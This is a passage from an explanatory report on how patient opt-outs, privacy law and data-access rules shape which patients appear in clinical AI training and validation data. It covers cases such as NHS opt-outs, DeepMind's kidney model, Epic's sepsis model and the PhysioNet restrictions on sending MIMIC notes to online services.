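Opt-outs affect studies of rare diseases more. Tazare and colleagues describe a study with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of people opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did. Opt-outs that aren't random can also create false patterns. For example, if having anxiety and having the cancer both affect whether people opt out, the remaining records may show a link between the two that doesn't exist.

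medConfidential replies that such warnings are always hypothetical, and that projects which look for real damage don't find any. It is right that nobody has demonstrated serious harm at England's current rates. But Tazare and colleagues explain why researchers can't measure the effect: they don't have the missing records. Only an organisation that still held them could train the same model with and without them, and that would be the kind of use those patients had refused.

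Opt-outs also remove fewer patients than some practical limits do. Either opt-out stops new data about a patient from reaching the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a large research database of GP records, as the health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in *Medical Records* (2026). But only 2,148 of England's 6,112 practices contribute to the database, and a technical problem prevents it from using patient data from 402 practices that have signed up, all of which use the same supplier's system. Its fees and licences can support at most 35% of the UK population. Because the database aims for a representative sample, this limit should reduce its size more than its representativeness.

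Opt-outs have begun to rise again. In a letter to MPs dated 21 August 2026, the health innovation minister, James Frith, reported about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months and attributed the rise to media interest (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). Palantir, an American software company, supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform. The increase is only about 0.1% of the population. Frith also put the opt-out rate before the 2021 surge at below 1%, which the NHS counts contradict.

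The National Data Guardian, an official adviser on patient confidentiality, explained in a statement that the opt-out didn't apply to Palantir's platform, because the NHS was using it only to support care. If patients opted out because of Palantir, their data would have been removed from research datasets but stayed in the platform.

### When a diagnosis removes the record

Rules can also remove part of a patient's history while keeping the patient in the data. In the United States, a regulation called Part 2 protects addiction treatment records more strictly than HIPAA protects other records. From 2013, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid (public insurance for poorer Americans) removed claims with substance-use codes from its identifiable research files.

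In a statement reproduced on The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, the agency explained that Part 2's exception for research covered treatment programmes but not insurers, so it could not share the claims without patients' consent. It left them in its public files and limited data sets. According to the blog's *In NEJM*, the deletions affected about 4.5% of Medicare's inpatient claims and 8% of Medicaid's, and Medicare's share was 6.8% for 2014 in later figures.

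A hospital claim lists the conditions treated during a stay, so deleting a claim because it mentions drug use also removes the other diagnoses on it. If 100 stays mention hepatitis C and 40 of those also mention drug use, the research file shows 60, and hepatitis C looks 40% less common than it is. In a 2016 letter in *JAMA*, Rough and colleagues reported that recorded inpatient diagnoses of hepatitis C and other conditions common among people who use drugs dropped suddenly in Medicaid data when the deletions began.

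For a model that predicts readmission, a missing claim can be worse than a missing patient. If a patient went home and returned a week later with an overdose, the second claim would be absent from the file, and the model would be trained as if the patient had not been readmitted.

HHS changed the regulation in January 2017 with *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records*, published in the Federal Register. The new version let insurers and other lawful holders of the records share them for research, and the agency began restoring the claims. This case ties a change in the data to an access rule more directly than any other case in this section, because the insurer already held the claims and had been sharing them.

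### The European opt-out

From March 2029, the European Health Data Space will give most patients in the EU a right to opt out. The law will also create national bodies to grant access to health data. Article 71, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), lets people opt out at any time without giving a reason, and change their minds later.

The opt-out applies only to permits that the access bodies approve after the patient opts out. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more, so a developer who already has one may keep using a patient's data long after she objects. Data holders also do not have to re-identify people in coded data just to find those who opted out.

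Member states may also pass laws that let some applicants use opted-out records. The applicant must be a public body with a public health mandate, or an organisation that carries out public health tasks or works for a public authority. It must need the data for public health, policy, official statistics or research of important public interest, and have no other timely and effective way to get it. A company building a sepsis model to sell would rarely qualify on its own, but it might if a health ministry had commissioned the model.

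The opt-out right covers only secondary use "under this Regulation", and the law does not affect existing or future contracts between institutions. If a hospital gives a developer records under a private agreement, the patient has to rely on GDPR and national law instead. Countries also have to build their own opt-out systems. EP PerMed's *TEHDAS2 Guidelines to Support the Practical Implementation* announced guidelines in 2026 to help them. If some countries make opting out much easier than others, or use the exceptions more freely, the same study could lose very different shares of patients in Lyon and Munich.

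### Whether to ask patients

One argument for consent is autonomy. A patient may object to a company profiting from her record even if nobody could identify her, and de-identification doesn't answer that objection. Consent can also let researchers collect more data from participants later. UK Biobank's volunteers have returned for scans and filled in further questionnaires, which researchers can't get from records used under a waiver of consent. Proceeding without people's agreement can also backfire, as it did in England in 2021, when more than a million people opted out in a month and the government put its database on hold.

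Supporters of waivers can answer that most of the people missing from opt-in data never refused but simply didn't return a form. If a model then works badly for them, they are worse off because of a decision they didn't make. The Dutch code of conduct for health research accepts a version of this argument. According to de Man and colleagues, researchers there may go without consent if asking would produce a low or selective response that they can't correct for, provided that patients can still object and the research is in the public interest.

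Patients' stated preferences don't clearly support either side. In Understanding Patient Data's survey of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026, 89% were comfortable with the use of their own data, but 49% said it depended on the situation. Support was 45% for research and 35% for developing AI and digital tools. medConfidential cites polling in which nearly half of people said they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the current rules. People often don't do what they tell pollsters they would, so the actual rate under a well-publicised opt-out is probably lower.

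The share of patients who want to opt out could still be well above today's opt-out rate of 5.6%. In the same survey, 36% of people didn't know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure, so not opting out is weak evidence of agreement. And 27% believed they had already opted out, so roughly four in five of them were wrong. If the NHS excluded everyone who believes they have opted out, the data would lose about five times as many patients as it does now, and the small distortion in the English example might no longer be small.

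## Where the training and validation patients came from

A patient who consents to every use of her record may still be missing from every dataset because her hospital has never prepared one. Preparing a dataset requires analysts to extract and clean the records, someone to de-identify them, a review board used to such requests, and lawyers to negotiate the data-sharing agreement. Large university hospitals already employ these people. A rural hospital with a few dozen beds would spend a lot to hire them and earn little in return, so its patients rarely end up in training data.

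### Three American states

*Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020) is the best-known count of where patients came from. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz found 74 studies, published between 2015 and 2019, that had trained image-reading software on American patients, and could locate at least one group of patients in 56 of them. California supplied patients to 22 of the 56, Massachusetts to 15, New York to 14, and Texas and Ohio to one each. Thirty-four states, including Florida, Illinois and Georgia, supplied none.

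According to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), 71% of the studies with a known location used patients from at least one of the three most common states, and about 60% used patients only from those states. Only a fifth of Americans live there.

HIPAA can't explain this pattern on its own, because it applies in all fifty states, and California has a further medical privacy law. Researchers cluster in the three states because they work at Stanford, Harvard's teaching hospitals and the big New York university hospitals, and the patients they study are concentrated there too. HIPAA probably adds to the effect, since it makes it much easier for researchers to get records from their own hospital than from any other.

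Kaushal and colleagues did not show that the resulting software works worse in Florida. Kaushal also warned that a developer with records from three states may never think of building a model for a disease that is common elsewhere, a problem no accuracy test would reveal.

More recent American counts mostly track test sites rather than states. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read the public summaries of 1,227 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2025. The share mentioning a test at more than one site rose over time from 20% to more than 50%. Some of that rise may reflect fuller summaries, and a device tested at several sites may still have been tested only at university hospitals. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues,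 2026) could link only 34 devices to registered trials. Of those trials, 23 took place only in the United States, and most were confined to single academic centres or well-funded health systems.

A dataset can resemble the national population in one respect and still come from very few places. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a shared American collection that began with scans of COVID-19 patients, had over 40,000 patients by August 2022, all from six contributing sites. Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, compared its patients with the census using the Jensen-Shannon distance:

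JSD(S, T) = √(½ KL(S‖M) + ½ KL(T‖M)), where KL(S‖M) = Σ S(x) log₂(S(x)/M(x))

Here S(x) and T(x) are the shares of group x in the dataset and in the population, and M is the average of the two distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions match exactly and 1 if they have no group in common. In the earlier consent example, where group B made up 30% of the hospital's patients but 17.6% of the data, the distance is about 0.12. That looks small even though group B lost two-fifths of its share, and you can't tell from the distance alone which group is underrepresented. Black people made up a larger share of the imaging collection than of the country's population, and race was missing for about 10% of the collection's patients.

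### China, the United States and other countries

China now appears to be the largest source of patients worldwide. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) traced 40.8% of the datasets in a sample of 2019 papers to the United States and 13.7% to China. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed studies, published up to January 2024, of AI already approved or in clinical use. Among the 164 studies that gave a location, 28.7% drew their patients from China, 18.9% from the United States and 6.7% from Britain. Seven studies drew on more than one country, and no study came from a low-income country.

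The two reviews sampled different kinds of study, so the difference between them doesn't clearly show a trend. But *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025), another recent review, also ranked China first, with 32% of about 390 studies when combined with Taiwan and Hong Kong. By contrast, about 75% of public abdominal CT datasets came from the United States, Canada and Europe, and only 9% from China, according to *State of abdominal CT datasets*. For this kind of scan at least, Chinese hospitals seem more willing to build models from their records than to publish those records.

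Many hospitals in low-income countries keep paper records and have few scanners, so developers would have little digital data to request even if the law allowed full access. Strict privacy law therefore probably doesn't explain why these countries are missing from the training and validation data.

Chen and colleagues also compared AI with clinicians who had judged the same cases. In the country or city where the AI was developed, the AI was right 82.9% of the time and the clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, the figures were 74.1% and 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sets of results came mostly from different products doing different tasks, so the AI's drop from 82.9% to 74.1% doesn't measure how a single model's accuracy changes when it is used somewhere new.

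The researchers say the AI matched clinicians in underrepresented groups, which seems generous. In lower-middle-income countries, the AI scored 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%. That gap is larger than the AI's advantage in richer countries, and it was not statistically significant probably because only about eight studies came from lower-middle-income countries.

### DeepMind's kidney model

In 2015 DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, agreed to build an app called Streams for the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. The app warned doctors when blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It applied a standard NHS formula and used no machine learning. To test it, the Royal Free gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, going back five years. *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the transfer in April 2016.

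The Royal Free trust had relied on patients' implied consent, on the grounds that the app was for their direct care. The National Data Guardian advised in February 2017 that this was the wrong legal basis, because DeepMind had received the records to test the app, not to treat patients. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the trust, as the data holder, had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. It had not properly told patients how their records would be used, and it had not shown that testing an app required so many records. The regulator made the trust sign a set of commitments and commission an audit, but didn't fine it or stop the app.

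In February 2018 DeepMind announced a partnership with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest integrated health system in the country. The VA supplied de-identified records of 703,782 adults from more than 1,200 hospitals and clinics. DeepMind used them to train a model to predict kidney injury, and published the results in *Nature* in July 2019. The model predicted 55.8% of episodes among hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, with two false alarms for every correct one. Only about 6% of the patients were women, and DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that the model performed less well for them.

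The order of events doesn't prove that the British privacy dispute led DeepMind to build a kidney model for American men. The VA had a far larger archive than one London trust, kept it in a single record system, and wanted to work on kidney injury. DeepMind also kept using British patient data. Under an agreement announced in July 2016, after the Royal Free story broke, it trained a model on de-identified eye scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and it published that work in 2018. The dispute may well have made a foreign partner more attractive, but settling the question would take evidence of how DeepMind chose.

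DeepMind did not release the trained kidney model, so Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan rebuilt its key features with VA records and published their results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They tested the reconstruction on veterans and on patients at Michigan's academic hospital, where the sexes were roughly balanced. It performed worse for women than for men in both groups. Updating it with Michigan's records largely closed the gap among Michigan's patients, but not among veterans.

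So the shortage of women in the original data was at most part of the problem. Women made up only 6% of the VA dataset, but that is still more than 40,000 women, more than all the adult patients in MIMIC-III. Female veterans may differ from other women in ways that the model handles badly, and adding women from elsewhere doesn't fix that. The Michigan team could discover this only because it had access to both VA records and its own hospital's records.

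### Two models tried in another country

Denmark has only about six million people, but its records are often used in clinical AI. Every resident has a personal number that links hospital visits across decades, and Danish law lets approved researchers use the national registers without asking each patient. GDPR applies in both Denmark and Germany, so the difference between the two countries comes from national law and long investment in the registers.

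In *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the order in which Danish patients received their diagnoses, then applied it to American veterans. Delphi-2M's developers trained their model of disease histories on UK Biobank's volunteers, then ran it on Danish records without retraining it.

| | Pancreatic cancer model | Delphi-2M |
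|---|---|---|
| Source of the home data | Danish hospital register: about 6 million patients, 24,000 with the cancer | UK Biobank: about 403,000 volunteers for training |
| Patients abroad | About 3 million US veterans, 3,900 with the cancer | About 1.9 million people in Denmark |
| AUC at home | 0.88 | 0.69, averaged over many diseases |
| AUC abroad | 0.71 | 0.67, averaged in the same way |
| AUC after retraining abroad | 0.78 | Not retrained |

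The pancreatic cancer model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing when it was tested on patients across the Atlantic, while Delphi-2M lost about a tenth. The smaller loss doesn't show that Delphi-2M is the better model, because its AUC was calculated among people of similar age and the same sex. That is a harder test, since a model can't raise its score by predicting more illness in older people.

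The difference in how well the models transferred between countries is easier to interpret. Britain and Denmark both have public health systems and use the same international diagnosis codes. The Danish cancer model was trained on a whole population and then tested on American veterans, who were mostly men. American doctors also use diagnosis codes for billing, and the veterans' histories were shorter but had more entries per patient. A model trained on sequences of Danish codes can easily make wrong predictions from American ones.

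Retraining on veterans' records recovered less than half of the loss. The much smaller number of cancer cases in those records probably explains some of the remaining gap. Placido and colleagues could retrain the model because some of them worked for the VA's Boston health system. A Danish company with the same model but no partner at the VA could not have retrained it on those records, and might never have learned that it performed worse on veterans.

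In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), a later team from the VA and its academic partners, trained a new model on the VA's own data. The data covered 19,426 veterans with the cancer and about 15.9 million without it. They found that adding prescriptions to diagnoses improved the predictions. Their data included five times as many cases as the earlier American data, but came from the same mostly male population.

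Data that is easy to obtain can dominate a field even when patients gave full consent. *AI in imaging* cites a review in which 71% of the published algorithms for diagnosing or predicting neurodegenerative diseases relied on the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). ADNI recruits volunteers in North America, most of them white and well educated. Many models use their scans because ADNI shares them with researchers who apply.

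### Why European records often lack ethnicity

The Danish test of Delphi-2M can't show whether the model works equally well for different ethnic groups, because Danish registers record where people and their parents were born but not their ethnicity. UK Biobank does record ethnicity, but about 94% of its volunteers are white.

GDPR treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data, as it does health information, but it doesn't forbid hospitals from recording ethnicity, and British hospitals routinely do. The lack of ethnicity data in much of Europe predates GDPR. France has restricted such data since 1978, and its Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not be based on ethnic or racial origin. French hospitals usually have no record of patients' ethnicity to give developers. German official statistics also omit ethnicity, largely because of how the Nazi state used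 population records.

Where the information does exist, the EU's AI Act offers a way to use it. Article 10(5) of the original 2024 law let companies that develop high-risk AI systems, which will include many AI medical devices, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that provision to a new Article 4a. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is separate from the proposed changes to GDPR, which are still under negotiation.

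A provider may now use sensitive data for this purpose only where strictly necessary, and only if it meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the provider applies strong security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
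- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The main change is that the permission now also covers deployers, such as a hospital that uses a sepsis model, and providers of AI that isn't high-risk. They may check for biases likely to harm health, infringe fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, but the law doesn't require them to. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection regulators advised in January that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary, and the final text keeps that test. The duties on high-risk medical devices won't apply until 2 August 2028, but developers can already use Article 4a to prepare for them.

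The permission is useful for clinical AI, but narrow. It doesn't help when a hospital has left the ethnicity field blank. Because sharing is banned, a company can't give the data to a university to confirm its result, and because the data must be deleted, the check is harder to repeat when the model changes.

Models can predict race from chest X-rays with surprising accuracy, but using them to supply the missing labels looks unsafe. In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues trained models to predict race, sex and age from American X-rays, then ran them on seven collections from other countries. The sex and age models mostly still worked, but the race models gave results far from what each country's census would suggest. This is a rough check, because the foreign collections had no race labels for individual patients.

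### What American device files disclose

American hospitals routinely record race, and HIPAA's Safe Harbor method lets them keep it in de-identified records, along with sex and most ages. Companies therefore have little excuse under HIPAA for not knowing the race, sex and age of their test patients, but the public files on their products seldom include this information.

*Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* recounts an investigation by the health news outlet STAT of 161 AI products approved between 2012 and 2020. The number of patients used to test the product was disclosed for only 73, with a breakdown by sex for 13 of these and by race for 7. Among the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023, only 31 (4.5%) described the demographics of the study patients. The summaries gave separate results by sex for 49 devices (7%),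 by age for 37 (5%) and by race or ethnicity for 17 (2.5%).

Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only 9 of the 34 registered trials reported results for any subgroup: 5 by sex, 4 by age and 3 by race or ethnicity.

An empty line in a public file can mean that nobody collected the information, that the hospital had it and didn't send it to the developer, or that the company had it and didn't publish it. A study of 24 devices for dementia helps to tell these apart, because the researchers checked journal articles as well as the FDA's summaries. HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices* gives these counts for validation data:

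| Dementia devices reporting | In the FDA's public summary | In a journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Any validation data | 2 | 10 |
| Patients' age | 0 | 8 |
| Patients' sex | 1 | 7 |
| Patients' race or ethnicity | 1 | 0 |

For most of the devices with a published validation study, then, the FDA's summary left out the patients' ages and sexes even though somebody knew them. Some articles may describe different tests from the ones the company submitted, and the FDA may have seen more than it published. For 12 of the 24 devices, the researchers found nothing about training or validation data in either the FDA's summaries or journal articles. The counts for training data are less certain. *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, a conference abstract by the same team (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2025), lists 8 devices with training data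 reported in journal articles, whereas the earlier letter counted 5.

Race is harder to interpret, because it was missing from nearly all the articles too. A company that used ADNI could have reported race, since ADNI records it, but a company that licensed scans from hospitals may never have received it. An image file's header normally includes age and sex, but race is in the patient's health record, which someone has to link to the image. Under Expert Determination, privacy risk can also be an obstacle to including race. In the earlier matching example, the expert enlarged a group to 24 men to lower each man's risk of being identified to about 4%. If only two of the 24 are Black, adding race to the file raises the risk for those two to 50%.

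Almost every hospital record includes the patient's sex, so access rules can hardly explain why a study would leave it out. Yet Otokiti and colleagues found that 31% of clinical AI studies worldwide, and 23% of American ones, didn't report the sex of their training patients. Race was missing from 84% of studies worldwide and 44% of American ones. The gap between race and sex was much wider outside the United States, which may be because hospitals there never recorded race, although researchers in Japan or China may also have seen no reason to mention it. Most of the information missing from the American studies was probably in hospital records, and a journal or the FDA could have required studies to report it without any change to HIPAA.

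## Whether outsiders could test clinical AI systems

When a company publishes an accuracy figure without describing the patients behind it, a hospital can't tell whether the figure would hold for its own patients, so someone else has to repeat the test. An independent tester needs the model or at least its outputs, suitable patient records, permission to use them together, and freedom to publish the result. Privacy law controls access to the records and part of the permission, while contracts and trade secrecy control most of the rest.

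Many health records lack the detail needed to test a clinical AI system. A researcher testing a sepsis model has to know which patients developed sepsis and the hour of every blood test, antibiotic order and alarm. A hospital with such records can run the model itself or send the records to whoever has the model.

HIPAA doesn't stop anyone from publishing an AUC, because a statistic calculated from thousands of patients identifies nobody. But its research rules do apply to a test designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Software licences can be more restrictive than HIPAA, since vendors sometimes forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission.

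| What the tester needs | What privacy law controls | What else can prevent the test |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its outputs | Little, unless the model could reveal records used to train it | Trade secrecy; the price and terms of a licence |
| Suitable records | Who may receive them, and in what form | The data holder's refusal; missing outcomes or times |
| Permission to combine them | Any transfer of records to the model's owner | A licence that limits how customers may use the model |
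| Freedom to publish | Details that could identify a patient | Confidentiality clauses; a hospital's wish to keep its vendor happy |

A regulator could get round many of these obstacles by making independent testing a condition of sale.

### How Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic, which sells health record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, and Epic gave customers the model's performance figures in internal documents. As a customer, the University of Michigan's health system had both the model's scores and those patients' records, so its researchers didn't have to ask another institution for either.

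In 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and found sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic, its developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Michigan had set the alarm at a score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%, figures that also appear in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. They had given most of the 843 patients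 antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 were treated late, about one for every 38 hospitalizations flagged.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted cases billed as sepsis and dated each from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model tested that way gets credit for recognising cases that staff have already recognised. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and left out alarms that came after staff had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he thought a definition based on billing codes wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

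The timing of the scores can greatly change a test's result. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test of the same model on 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the AUC was 0.87, higher than Epic's own figure. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A tester who had only each patient's highest score and final diagnosis would have found an AUC of about 0.87 and could not have discovered that the model did worse on earlier scores.

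### Epic's reply, and the second version

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected that the 2021 study took a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. The company also told Fierce Healthcare that Michigan's threshold was rather low. That threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, whereas ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. Epic denied that the model was secret, since hospital administrators could see its full formula and customers could read its accuracy figures on a company website.

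A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms, as Epic said, but it would also have missed more cases, and the model was already missing 67% of them. No threshold would have changed the AUC of 0.63. Epic's answer about secrecy covers only its customers. A university whose hospital used another vendor's software had no way to get the formula or the scores. The Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", and a website for customers doesn't really address that complaint.

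External tests of the first version outside Michigan found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A comparison of hospitals, which the university summarised in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

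In June 2022 Epic said that the 2021 study did not reflect its updated model, according to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review. The updated model, version 2, replaces the original regression formula with a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Two groups have since tested version 2 on a large scale. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at the nine hospitals of Boston-based Mass General Brigham.

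| Test | Patients | AUC | Cases caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan (2021) | 38,455 hospitalizations | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four systems (2026) | 227,091 encounters | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60% | 7% to 14% |
| Version 2, four systems (2026) | The same encounters | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham (2026) | 198,494 encounters | 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis | 82% | 11% |

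The second version performed better than the first at all four health systems, and this time the results were consistent with the developer's figures. Epic had told the researchers in a Microsoft Teams meeting that it found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites it had chosen.

The 0.92 is not comparable with the 0.63 of 2021, however, because both 2026 studies included people who visited the emergency department and went home, and a model can easily rank most of them below a patient with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 under the definition most common in research, but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The fair comparison is between the two versions on the same patients. False alarms also remain a problem. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alarms for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12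 hours.

Mass General Brigham ran its test silently, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. This matters because the research definition of sepsis depends partly on whether staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a visible alarm prompts a doctor to order both, it can contribute to the diagnosis it predicted. The other four systems were already using version 2 for care, so their results may make it look somewhat more accurate than it is, although their sepsis rates didn't change after they introduced it. Only a hospital can run a silent test, and it has to do so before it switches the alarms on.

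HIPAA was barely an obstacle to either study. Review boards approved both without requiring patients' consent, and the four health systems pooled their results without sharing any patient data, a simple kind of federated testing. The harder requirements were being an Epic customer and employing people who could do the analysis. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them. Local retraining makes this worse because each hospital ends up with its own variant of the model, so a good result in Cleveland is weaker evidence that the variant in Atlanta works.

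No one has to act on a bad result, either. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

### Language models tested on exam questions

Testers of language models have less trouble obtaining the model, since anyone with an internet connection can use a general-purpose chatbot. Their main difficulty is getting real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated cases, 1,704 used exam-style questions, and only 1,048, or 23%, used real patient data. Nineteen of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to use the model or not and then track the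 results.

An earlier review by Bedi and colleagues found that only 5% of 519 studies used data from real patient care, according to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. Of those studies, 95.4% measured accuracy, 15.8% measured fairness and 1.2% measured calibration, which is whether an event that the model gives a 12% chance happens about 12% of the time. The rise from 5% to 23% may reflect real progress, but the reviews chose their studies differently and may have defined real patient data differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found a share close to the later figure, with 45 of 187 studies (24%) using real patients' data and another 48 giving too little detail to tell.

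Chen and colleagues counted 1,046 direct comparisons between models and people. The models did better in 33% of them, and the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the person had. A pass on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform on a ward, where nobody has already picked out the relevant facts and written them up.

### What PhysioNet allows researchers to send

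MIMIC is the obvious source of real notes, but PhysioNet, the MIT-run website that distributes it, restricts where the notes may go. Its licence forbids users from sharing access with anyone else, limits them to scientific research, and requires them to publish the code behind any paper. In *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), PhysioNet explained that the licence rules out pasting notes into ChatGPT or sending them to OpenAI's API. It suggested Microsoft's hosted version of the same models, provided the researcher opted out of human review.

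The current guidance, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), strongly recommends running models on the researcher's own computers. Its position on online services is a little hard to follow, because it repeats that the agreement prohibits sending data through APIs, then sets conditions for researchers who use them. Under those conditions, the company must not retain the data, train on it or let employees read the notes. PhysioNet adds that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a service can still log or cache what it receives, and that researchers who can't verify a company's practices should not use its service.

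PhysioNet's conditions on sending notes to outside services most affect the models people most want to test. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other models made up 65.7% of the models in Chen and colleagues' review, and most of them run only on a company's servers. A researcher can download an open model and test it on MIMIC without sending the notes anywhere. To test the latest ChatGPT on the same notes, the researcher has to find a service that meets PhysioNet's conditions and trust the company's description of its own systems.

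The restriction on MIMIC comes from a contract that the data holder wrote, not from HIPAA, since the records are de-identified. Like HIPAA, the contract is meant to prevent anyone from recognising a patient in the notes. A hospital that wants to test a company's chatbot on its own notes can do so under HIPAA if the company agrees to sign a business associate agreement.

Even approved uses can be slow to start. In June 2026 PhysioNet warned of significant delays in reviewing access applications after staffing changes in the research group that runs it. MIMIC is also a less independent test than it used to be. For example, Google trained the first MedGemma on MIMIC's chest X-rays, so testing that model on more images from the same collection would not be external validation.

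### Who may test from abroad

Since 2025, a researcher's country has also affected access to American health data. A Justice Department national security rule, in force since 8 April 2025, restricts transfers of large sets of Americans' sensitive data to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to people and organisations connected with them. Unlike HIPAA, the rule makes no exception for de-identified records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025) defines the data it covers "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". The rule applies to health data above a threshold of 10,000 people, about a quarter of the number in MIMIC-III.

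To comply, PhysioNet blocks some controlled-access datasets for users who connect from those countries or belong to institutions there, as it announced in *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) went further, barring all institutions in the six countries from its own repositories as of 4 April, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). The ban covers data on subjects including cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness, and applies to a cancer statistics database that Chinese scientists used heavily, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*.

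The rule is somewhat more favorable to companies than to independent testers. It has exemptions, with strict conditions, for medical device authorizations and for clinical investigations and post-market surveillance (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). A lecturer in Shanghai who wants to test an American team's published model on American notes probably qualifies for neither.

China now supplies more of the patients in clinical AI studies than any other country, so the restrictions exclude a large part of the field. Chinese researchers can still test models on their own hospitals' records. That may be the more useful test because it is external, but it can't show whether an American result was right. If a model fails in Shanghai, the American result may have been wrong, or the patients may differ.

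### How much of the shortage comes from access rules

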